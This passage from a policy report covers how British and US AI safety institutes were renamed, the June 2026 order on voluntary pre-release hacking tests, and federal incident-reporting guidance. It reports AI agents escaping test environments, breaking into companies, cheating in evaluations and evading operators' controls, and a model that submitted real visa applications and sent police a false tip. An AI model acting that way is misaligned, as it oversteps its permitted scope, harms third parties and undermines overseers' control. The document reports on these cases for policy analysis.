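According to Agence France-Presse, the AI Security Institute tests the most powerful models before release, but only if the companies agree. It has agreed a new research partnership with Google DeepMind. In April 2026 it published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated cyber attacks.

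The institute doesn't need a company's permission to test open-weight models, because anyone can download them. It found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same hacking ability as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

In Munich, Kyle said of the institute's tests of models from around the world that "we can't discuss these results publicly" and that Britain would share them with its allies. The institute has since published a good deal of its work, including the comparison with the two Chinese models. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public analysis of trends across the evaluations it had run since November 2023. The renamed institute has therefore done better at publishing its work than its predecessor did, though outsiders still can't tell how much it withholds.

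### The AI Now Institute's objection

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, worried more about the quality of the AI Security Institute's scrutiny than about what that institute had given up. AI Now's chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), welcomed the signs that the AI Security Institute might investigate the risks of using frontier AI in defence. But she warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could lead to these systems being approved before they were ready. She noted that frontier models have cyber vulnerabilities and that an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data used to train them. She wanted evaluators to be "insulated from industry partnerships".

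The government had announced such a partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, in the same press release as the new name. The partnership covered the use of AI in public services. Kyle treated such ties as an advantage. He said in Munich that the institute's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the leading companies, because working with them let the government test new capabilities.

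That explains how the institute gets access to models, but it doesn't address Khlaaf's point about independence. If a company can withdraw access whenever it likes, the institute has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The institute's findings suggest that this hasn't made it timid. In their letter to Burnham, the directors wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. But these findings concern frontier models in general, while Khlaaf warned about clearing particular systems for military use. The public is unlikely to see much of that testing.

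### Which institutes kept "safety"

The United States followed Britain in June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Canada and Singapore, however, were still using "safety" in 2026, as the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) shows. Japan and South Korea had each opened an AI Safety Institute in 2024, and India announced one in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. Australia, which is in close contact with London and Washington, announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2025, nine months after Britain had dropped the name.

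France's body is called INESIA, which the British institute translates as the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. That translation may make it sound closer to the British model than it is, because French uses *sécurité* for much of what English divides between safety and security. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, for example, has *sécurité* in its French name. France announced INESIA before Britain renamed its institute, so France was not following Kyle's example.

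The European Union's AI Office has neither "safety" nor "security" in its name, but the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* describes it as an "AI safety enforcement agency". The office enforces law, unlike the institutes in Britain, Canada and Singapore, so the names of these bodies indicate little about their powers.

### The international network

The institutes also renamed their joint network. Members from nine countries and the European Union launched it as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In its mission statement, the network described its members as technical organisations that "aim to advance AI safety" and said it would begin a new phase of international cooperation on the subject (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

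In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, officials gave vague reasons for the change, saying that it reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. They also stressed that public trust would help people adopt AI and create jobs. Britain became the network's coordinator. The trade publication MLex pointed out the missing word in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

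No country left, and the German Marshall Fund counts the United States' continued membership as evidence that it had not abandoned AI safety altogether. A name without "safety" may have made it easier for American officials to stay, though no government gave this as a reason.

The network's later work is mostly about how to test models. Members met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability, and keeping proper logs. Evaluators can use these methods whether they are worried about a terrorist or a malfunction. The Canadian institute contributed a paper arguing for as much openness as possible about how tests work, except for details that could help someone build a weapon or get around a model's safeguards.

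"Measurement" commits the members to less than "safety" did. A laboratory can accurately measure a model's ability to deceive people without taking a view on whether anyone should release the model. However, the original network could not stop a release either, so the members gave up a stated aim rather than a power.

### The summits

The international summits dropped the word "safety" from their titles even earlier. The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in November 2023 was followed by the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The Seoul talks still covered safety and produced a statement of intent on cooperation in "AI Safety Science", which the founders of the network later cited. Paris was a bigger change. Kraus writes that the summit focused heavily on economic opportunity and ended with investment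 pledges in the hundreds of billions.

Kraus thinks Trump's return was a major factor in this, but notes that France had begun planning its summit well before the American election. France had proposed binding European rules for general-purpose models, but 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing them. In between, ChatGPT had set off a wave of investment, and the French company Mistral had raised €105 million. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French digital minister, warned that the costs of complying with European law could kill the company. Commercial hopes had therefore begun to change how governments talked about AI before Vance spoke in Paris.

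The G7, a group of large democracies, moved in the same direction. Its 2023 code of conduct asked AI developers to test for biological threats and for models that could replicate themselves. Kraus found that the word "safety" does not appear in the G7's 2025 statement on AI. The main dangers the leaders mentioned were the strain on power grids and the risk of being left out of the technological revolution.

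### "AI safety" returns in London

British ministers began using the word "safety" again in 2026 but did not restore it to the institute's name. In June, the AI Security Institute published a joint statement by Britain and Germany on "advanced AI safety and security". In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) quoted the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, saying that a new biosecurity laboratory would help Britain lead the world in "AI safety and security".

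Burnham went further on 30 November in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, where he proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Its main principle would be that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He also wanted developers to be open about risks, independent experts to check how developers manage those risks, and the public to have confidence that AI is a force for good. Burnham asked the institute to publish proposals for international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in December, and offered its expertise to other countries.

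His choice of words went against the German Marshall Fund's advice on working with the Trump administration. The fund had recommended that Europeans present joint projects as work on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, children's safety or privacy, and avoid calling them AI safety initiatives. The United States belongs to the G20, and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

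## The US AI Safety Institute after two renamings

The American institute has had three names in under three years. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". It has remained part of NIST.

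Britain's institute stopped working on bias when ministers renamed it, but it later got more money and published more. The American institute has a flat budget and no permanent director, and it has reportedly stopped publishing reports on the leading models. Its mission is also narrower than it was in 2024, which is the only one of these problems that coincided with a renaming.

### The mission under each name

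NIST (2024) said the AI Safety Institute's purpose was to "advance the science of AI safety" and address the risks of advanced systems. It said the institute's tests and guidelines would "help accelerate safe AI innovation", so even under Biden the official description presented safety as a way to speed up innovation. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, also wanted the institute to work on watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that people can identify it.

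The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) explained the first new name. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", though the institute had never had the power to censor or regulate anyone. He promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". His next sentence said CAISI would ensure that commercial systems "remain secure to our national security standards", so he kept national security as the reason to test AI while rejecting it as a reason to regulate AI.

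He then gave CAISI six duties. The table sets them against what officials had said about the AI Safety Institute.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Guidelines for safe innovation | Best practices for the security of AI systems, and help for industry with voluntary standards |
| Risks to evaluate | The risks of advanced AI systems in general | "Demonstrable" risks to national security, such as cyber, biological and chemical ones |
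| Companies | Voluntary agreements on testing | Voluntary agreements on testing |
| The AI race | Not mentioned | Assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition |
| Adversaries' models | Not mentioned | Look for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence |
| Other federal agencies | A joint taskforce with defence, energy, homeland security and health bodies on testing for national security risks | Develop and run tests with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence bodies |
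| Other governments | Talks with allies on fair conditions for companies | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and secure American dominance of standards |

In Lutnick's statement, the word "safety" appears only in the institute's old name. His examples of risk match the cyber and weapons dangers in Biden's 2023 order, but leave out loss of control, which was also in the order. He introduced them with "such as", so the list is open, but "demonstrable" looks like a deliberate limit. In June 2025 a sceptic could have used that word to exclude loss of control, because most of the evidence then came from laboratory experiments. Agents broke out of test environments in 2026, so the word now supports including loss of control.

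CAISI's duties differ for American and foreign models. It has to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems, but no duty mentions looking for it in American ones. Lutnick's introduction refers to threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad", so the staff could still look for it in American models. CAISI also has to defend American technology against foreign regulators. That is in tension with testing the technology, because those regulators could use a damning CAISI report on an American model to support their case.

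The second renaming hardly changed the mission. In late November 2026, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* listed Lutnick's six duties almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other difference is that it refers to "NIST staff" where Lutnick named the agency's Information Technology Laboratory. NIST was also quick to use the new vocabulary elsewhere, and last edited its general page on AI, now NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September, the day after Trump's order.

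Officials stressed different parts of the mission at different times. In slides for a briefing on 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI:

- spreading AI through the American economy
- shaping the international environment so that other countries adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting secure deployment
- protecting American AI from adversaries.

Two of the five are about adoption. None mentions testing whether models help people make weapons, though officials may have counted that under secure deployment.

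In an opinion article a month after Lutnick's statement, Carvao (2025) wrote that "language is never neutral" and that the new name marked a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. The duties support his claim about competitiveness. They are weaker evidence for his claim about speed, since none of them shortens or waives a test.

### What officials cut and what they kept

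NIST began removing the old vocabulary in early March 2025, three months before Lutnick's announcement, when it sent members of the institute's consortium an updated research agreement. The agreement instructed partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. In April, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that Trump's directive against "ideological bias" had begun to reach government scientists and their partners.

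An instruction about written objectives doesn't prove that anyone abandoned an experiment. Researchers who study how models help with cyber attacks can easily describe the same work as security, though relabeling is harder for those who study whether models treat job applicants fairly.

The institute was also at risk for reasons that had little to do with wording. In February 2025, sources told Axios to expect 497 job losses across NIST. Fortune (2025) pointed out that gutting the institute would not fit Lutnick's stated views, since he had said at his confirmation hearing that NIST "has some of the greatest scientists in the world". Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* reported that, before Trump took office, groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other companies were urging Congress to fund the institute and make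 it permanent. Congress had not done so by June, so Lutnick could rewrite the mission in a press release. The new name may have made it easier for him to keep the institute, though he never gave that as a reason.

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for changes to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that helps organisations find and reduce the risks of their AI systems. WBHM's *Trump’s new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* reported that officials planned to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, climate change and misinformation. On the same day, Trump signed an order that stops federal agencies from buying chatbots with a partisan bias, by which he meant ideas such as diversity programmes and critical race theory.

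Trump called these ideas "an existential threat to reliable AI" in the order, WBHM reported. NIST defines a reliable system as one that does what somebody requires of it, so the phrase only makes sense if the buyer requires a particular kind of political neutrality. The government removed "AI fairness" from researchers' objectives but remained interested in bias, making "ideological bias" a matter for federal contracts. ChinaTalk's *Trump's AI Action Plan*, a mostly friendly commentary, asked whether declaring that a model objectively reflects the truth is itself a social engineering agenda.

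The Plan kept much of the technical side of AI safety. It supported evaluations, including reliability tests, and research on control and interpretability, or working out how a model arrives at its outputs. It also encouraged evaluations of Chinese models, which ChinaTalk welcomed.

The clearest later result of the Plan is NIST's work on AI incidents. More than 400 people attended a workshop on the subject in May 2026, and the agency then decided to update its main guide to incident response. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering two parts. The first would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI. The second would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm, including failures without an attacker. NIST has not committed to the second part, but it is considering it to carry out the plan of a president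 who avoids the word "safety".

### The consortium

In May 2026 NIST renamed the institute's group of outside partners the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. According to The National, NIST said the new name reflected "newly expanded goals" of innovation and adoption, and that it had to reorient the group to carry out the Action Plan. NIST invited new organisations to join and promised to "continue some of its previous work", which implies that the rest would end.

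The consortium's work changed less than the talk of adoption suggested. NIST announced six task groups on measurement and evaluation, roughly what a safety consortium would also do. It has since planned a Task Group 8 on agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment, whose work on containment addresses loss of control. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, members of that group commented on NIST's October guidance on agents that evade their operators' controls.

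### Powers, money and directors

Like the AI Safety Institute before it, the centre can't compel a company to do anything. The reporting duties in Biden's order had ended more than four months before Lutnick's statement.

The centre's budget of $10 million a year did not fall when its name changed. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* compares this with eight times as much in Britain. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a company blog post and a weak source, gives the same amount for 2024 and 2025, about half a percent of NIST's $1.85 billion budget. Lutnick gave the centre additional work on foreign models and international competition, so the same money now has to cover more. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

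The centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 a new one lost the job within days of starting. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, who runs the whole of NIST, then became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and he was still doing both jobs in November. Associated Press also mentions other staff departures. An acting director who also has to run NIST is badly placed to resist pressure from above or to insist on publishing an awkward result.

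### Access to models

The government's access to AI models has improved, at least on paper. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to work with the AI Safety Institute on evaluating their main models. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI were also going to give the government early access to unreleased models, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026, DIGITIMES). An executive order in June then asked developers to submit new models for review. All of these arrangements are voluntary.

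Federal purchasing might give the centre more influence. NIST lists an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, to support evaluating AI when agencies buy it. Testing is voluntary, but companies may be more willing to take part if it helps them win federal customers.

One project has continued under all three names. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, signed a research agreement with the AI Safety Institute in February 2025. The first result, DualChem, came out in late October 2026, after the institute had become CAISSI. DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a protein. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. The models typically got half the questions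 right, and the best got about 67%.

More worryingly, models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it might have a harmful use. Madhu Sehwag, the project's research lead, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

Scale's policy chief told FedScoop that the government had chosen chemistry, which is on Lutnick's list of risks. Scale sensibly keeps the questions secret so that models can't learn them in advance, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how good the questions are. The company also has a commercial interest, since it would like to build similar tests for the government on other subjects.

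### The halt in publication

On 10 June 2026 Hsiao reported that the Trump administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. Hsiao's account relied on a newspaper's anonymous sources. But in August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, which suggests that outsiders could see the effect.

Associated Press overstated the change when it wrote in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". After the Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June, the centre published an assessment of it, so at least one model evaluation came out after the reported instruction. The centre also took part in the October guidance on incidents. Its research blog includes a post on agents that cheat in evaluations, a fault that can occur without an attacker.

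The centre seems to have stopped telling the public what the leading American models can do. The two evaluations of named models on NIST's pages in November 2026 were both of Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The British government's institute had published an evaluation of a recent American model, Claude Mythos Preview.

Security could justify some of this silence, but the British institute has managed to publish results on models' hacking ability without giving out instructions.

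The White House has also been reluctant to explain how the tests work. In September 2026 the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act. But in November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents on the voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

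### Closer to the president

The White House has been taking a larger part in running the centre since about April 2026, when Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports the invitation, citing The Information. By 12 October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

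Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office. All of these sources were anonymous. They agree that control was moving towards the White House but differ on how formal the move was.

Critics worry that political appointees could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would shape policy on powerful AI systems. Others think working closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

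The hope of more influence is reasonable, because a test result matters more when it reaches someone who can act on it, and a small office in a measurement agency is easy to ignore. The centre's allocation was still $10 million in November, though agencies' budgets change slowly. The bigger problem is that the move coincides with the halt in publication. If the centre still published its evaluations, outside experts could compare them with their own tests and notice if somebody had softened a finding. Without the reports, the public has to trust the officials the critics suspect.

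### Which losses came from the names

The second renaming is a fairly clean test of a name's own effect, because Trump's order changed the word for AI across the executive branch and was not aimed at the centre. The centre's duties stayed the same afterwards. The reports had reportedly stopped, Fall had resigned, and Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre before it became CAISSI, so the new name caused none of these changes.

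The name CAISI does not convincingly explain the halt in publication either. Lutnick had chosen it a year earlier, and the centre kept publishing for much of that year. In a parallel case at the Pentagon, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads an independent office that reviews new weapons, kept the same title but removed all the office's public reports from its website, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A defence official said that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build a detailed picture of American weaknesses from the reports. Critics saw an attempt to avoid oversight, since the office had already lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget.

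That parallel is imperfect, because the AI centre's budget has not fallen. But two testing offices in different departments withdrew from public view at around the same time, and only one had been renamed. A general distrust of disclosure in the administration would explain both cases.

The first renaming is harder to judge because Lutnick announced the new name and the new duties together. He could have given the same duties to a body still called the AI Safety Institute. The March 2025 instructions to partner researchers show that the policy was already changing under the old name. Both the new name and the new duties probably follow from Trump's January 2025 order, which put American dominance first and told agencies to undo anything that hindered it.

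The written duties still affect what staff at the centre can justify studying. None of the six duties covers research on how chatbots respond to users in distress. Staff who want to study agents that stray from their tasks would have to argue that such agents are a demonstrable risk to national security.

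## Pre-release testing under an order on innovation and security

In a June 2026 executive order on "innovation and security", Trump asked AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The order never uses the word "safety". It gives the main decision to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects secret government networks, and does not mention the renamed institute.

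### From Mythos to a cancelled signing

In April 2026 Anthropic said it would limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that Mythos had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic shared it only with a small group of companies. Binkley (2026), in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, reported for the Associated Press that banks and other institutions grew worried and that administration officials repeatedly brought up the model's abilities. Some cybersecurity experts told Reuters that fears of unfettered hacking were overstated (Freifeld, Godoy and colleagues, 2026, *Trump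 delays AI order over concerns about China race*).

That spring, officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order. Tom's Hardware cites reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. By May the proposed review was voluntary, and companies were negotiating over its length. Gold and Holmes (2026) report in *White House postpones executive order on AI* that one version gave the government up to 90 days with a model before launch, while some companies wanted less time, such as 14 days. They also noticed that a recent announcement of new testing agreements between NIST and several companies had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website.

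Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of AI executives, but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead". He said the order "could've been a blocker" but did not say which provisions he disliked. Freifeld and colleagues reported that industry advocates feared losing profits if the order slowed model releases or led companies to change how their models performed.

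Trump signed a revised order twelve days later, on 2 June. It cut the government's review period from 90 days to at most 30, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The cut may be smaller than it looks, because the two figures may not be directly comparable. In the signed text, the 30 days come before a developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", who would get it before the public. Gold and Holmes describe the 90 days as a period before public release. The government could therefore see a model well over 30 days before the public does.

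### How a model becomes "covered"

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models meet it after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. NIST has only a consulting role.

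Hacking ability is the only criterion for whether a model is covered. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that tends to evade supervision, would not qualify on those grounds.

Suppose a company is developing a model that it suspects could break into a bank's network. It can ask the government whether the order covers the model. If it does, the company can give officials access for up to 30 days, with protections for its trade secrets. The company and the government then choose the trusted partners together. These partners get the model early so they can find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers have anything similar.

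Trump did not define a trusted partner. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example. In the order, Trump also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. He told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The Congressional Research Service says the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for the next financial year.

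The order gives officials no power to delay a release or demand changes if the tests go badly. Trump also wrote that nothing in the section on testing authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This doesn't remove officials' powers under other laws, and Congress could still require testing.

The government has also applied pressure in other ways. By July it had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. Shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could "open the door to potential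 weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Mondaq's legal commentary *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that taking part in the voluntary framework may be close to mandatory in practice, because companies that refuse risk official scrutiny and damage to their reputation.

Companies mostly welcomed the order. Victoria Espinel, who heads a trade group for large software firms, praised its "voluntary and phased approach" in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). OpenAI called the order a step forward but asked for mandatory testing of the most powerful models, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The article noted that mandatory testing would also favour large, well-funded companies such as OpenAI.

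### The August framework and the NSA's two roles

A White House official said the administration had finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Rogue AI agents had broken into real companies a few weeks earlier, but the framework remained voluntary and limited to testing models' hacking abilities. Outsiders know little about its terms because the White House has declined to release key documents.

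The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written by Mingyan Liu, objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the government can check either decision. If a flaw in the benchmark causes a dangerous model to score below the threshold, nobody will ask its developer for access, and outside experts will never learn of the mistake.

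The order divides the work slightly more than this criticism suggests, since three departments design the benchmark together. It is also unclear whether the "determination" it gives to the NSA's director means setting the threshold, designating each model, or both. On any reading, though, one official makes the decision and the evidence is secret.

Liu proposes that the Pentagon bring in outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for funding. The agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, so that people can judge whether a company deserved early access.

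The proposal would probably catch technical errors. It would do less about political pressure, because the centres already work for the agencies whose judgements they would check. Publishing the criteria for trusted partners looks like the easier reform, since explaining why a hospital network qualifies need not reveal how to hack one.

### The October demand for incident reports

The order covers a model's capabilities before release, but in October 2026 the administration turned to incidents that models had already caused. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load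 and the model found the real one. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. An Anthropic model had also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

The Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force Trump had set up days earlier, responded on 9 October. It declared that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and pointed out that it specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

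This does not appear to be a legal requirement. The statement cited a memorandum of understanding with the companies, apparently the voluntary accord they had signed in September. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that on 17 October Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, pointed to the visa applications as an example of why it was considering mandatory reporting. The task force would have little reason to consider this if the statement had already created the duty. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Clayton had told CNBC the day before that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would enforce the law against wrongdoing involving AI. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is designing the reporting process, and the task force's 120 days run out in February 2027.

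Immediate disclosure would also have solved only part of the problem in Philadelphia, because most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the false tip. The model sent the tip in July, and Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October.

NIST, the NSA and CISA published more detailed but voluntary guidance on 16 October. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator had put in place. The definition includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company, but excludes those in which the agent is mainly following an attacker's hidden instructions. Two security agencies have therefore helped define a type of failure that is not mainly caused by attackers, though a security remit might have been expected to leave it out.

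The guidance also covers near misses, events that could foreseeably have led to a control incident. Companies can report both near misses and control incidents to the three agencies. They are supposed to keep logs that are hard to tamper with, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. Under the definition, companies judge for themselves which actions are "significant". Hoefer warns that a candid report of what engineers knew, and when, helps prevent the next incident but could also help someone sue the company.

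A separate federal rule, under White House review since October, would require many companies in critical sectors to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that it will take effect in early 2027. The rule is designed for companies whose own systems suffer an incident, so if an AI agent broke into a utility, the utility would have to report it, but the agent's developer might not have to.

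Another plan, for a self-regulatory organisation of companies that make the most advanced models, reached a draft order before it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Bills in Congress that would require testing or incident reports had not become law by late November. Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that California already requires large developers to report critical incidents, so the state had a clearer duty in force than the federal government did.

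### Compared with Biden's order

| | Biden, October 2023 | Trump, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control | Hacking |
| Models | Those trained with more than a set amount of computing | Those above a classified level of hacking ability |
| What developers provide | Training plans, security measures and the results of their own tests | Access to the model for up to 30 days |
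| Obligation | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Openness | Public threshold, but the government would not name the companies | Classified threshold and no published criteria for trusted partners |

Trump's order is narrower and weaker than Biden's, but a company that takes part gives the government more access than Biden's order required. Biden's reporting rules relied on tests that developers ran themselves, so the reports could miss dangers the developers hadn't tested for. Government testers with access to the model can run their own tests. Testing a model's abilities is also a better guide to danger than measuring the computing used to train it, but because the threshold is secret, developers can't tell whether their models will be covered.

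Biden's order was not very open in practice either. When companies began reporting in January 2024, the Commerce Department declined to say which companies had to report, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). Industry groups complained at the time that government review would slow innovation, much as they did before Trump cancelled the signing of his order.

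The Congressional Research Service describes Trump's order as part of an apparent shift from safety to security, and gives protecting AI from cyber attacks as an example of security. That example doesn't cover the order's main test, which measures whether a model can attack other systems. Trump still addressed control in a separate memorandum on 5 June, in which he told national security agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The June order contains no such test for models sold to other customers.

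### Whether the wording made the order possible

One explanation for the order is that Trump accepted the tests because they were called "security" and would have refused them as "safety". The rival explanation is that Mythos and similar models alarmed officials enough that they would have acted whatever the tests were called.

The timing favours the second explanation. Administration officials began using the language of security in early 2025, more than a year before Trump asked every leading developer for early access. He made that request within about two months of the Mythos announcement. Mondaq calls models like Mythos the "catalyst" for the change.

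The cancelled signing also counts against the first explanation. The May draft was already voluntary and had a section on cybersecurity, yet Trump rejected it because he feared losing the lead over China. Reporters identified a shorter review as the main change in the final version. If the shorter review persuaded him, reducing the burden on companies mattered more than the wording.

The order's narrow scope also suggests that Mythos did more to prompt the testing than the security wording did. Biological weapons are a national security threat, so that wording would have allowed Trump to include a biological test. He ordered a test only for hacking, where Mythos had just shown striking ability. This evidence isn't decisive, because officials may have thought that the existing agreements with CAISI covered biology well enough.

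The wording probably still made the order easier to sign. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented it as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the country "the global leader in AI innovation". Trump opened the order by attacking the "bureaucratic constraints" of the Biden years, which made a reversal look like a continuation of existing policy. Treating the tests as a security matter also made it natural to hand them to the NSA and classify the benchmark, so outsiders can't check the results.

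## The order to call AI "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The order renamed the technology itself, whereas earlier renamings had changed what governments called their work on the dangers of AI. Researchers already used the new term for something far more capable than any existing system.

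### What the order covers

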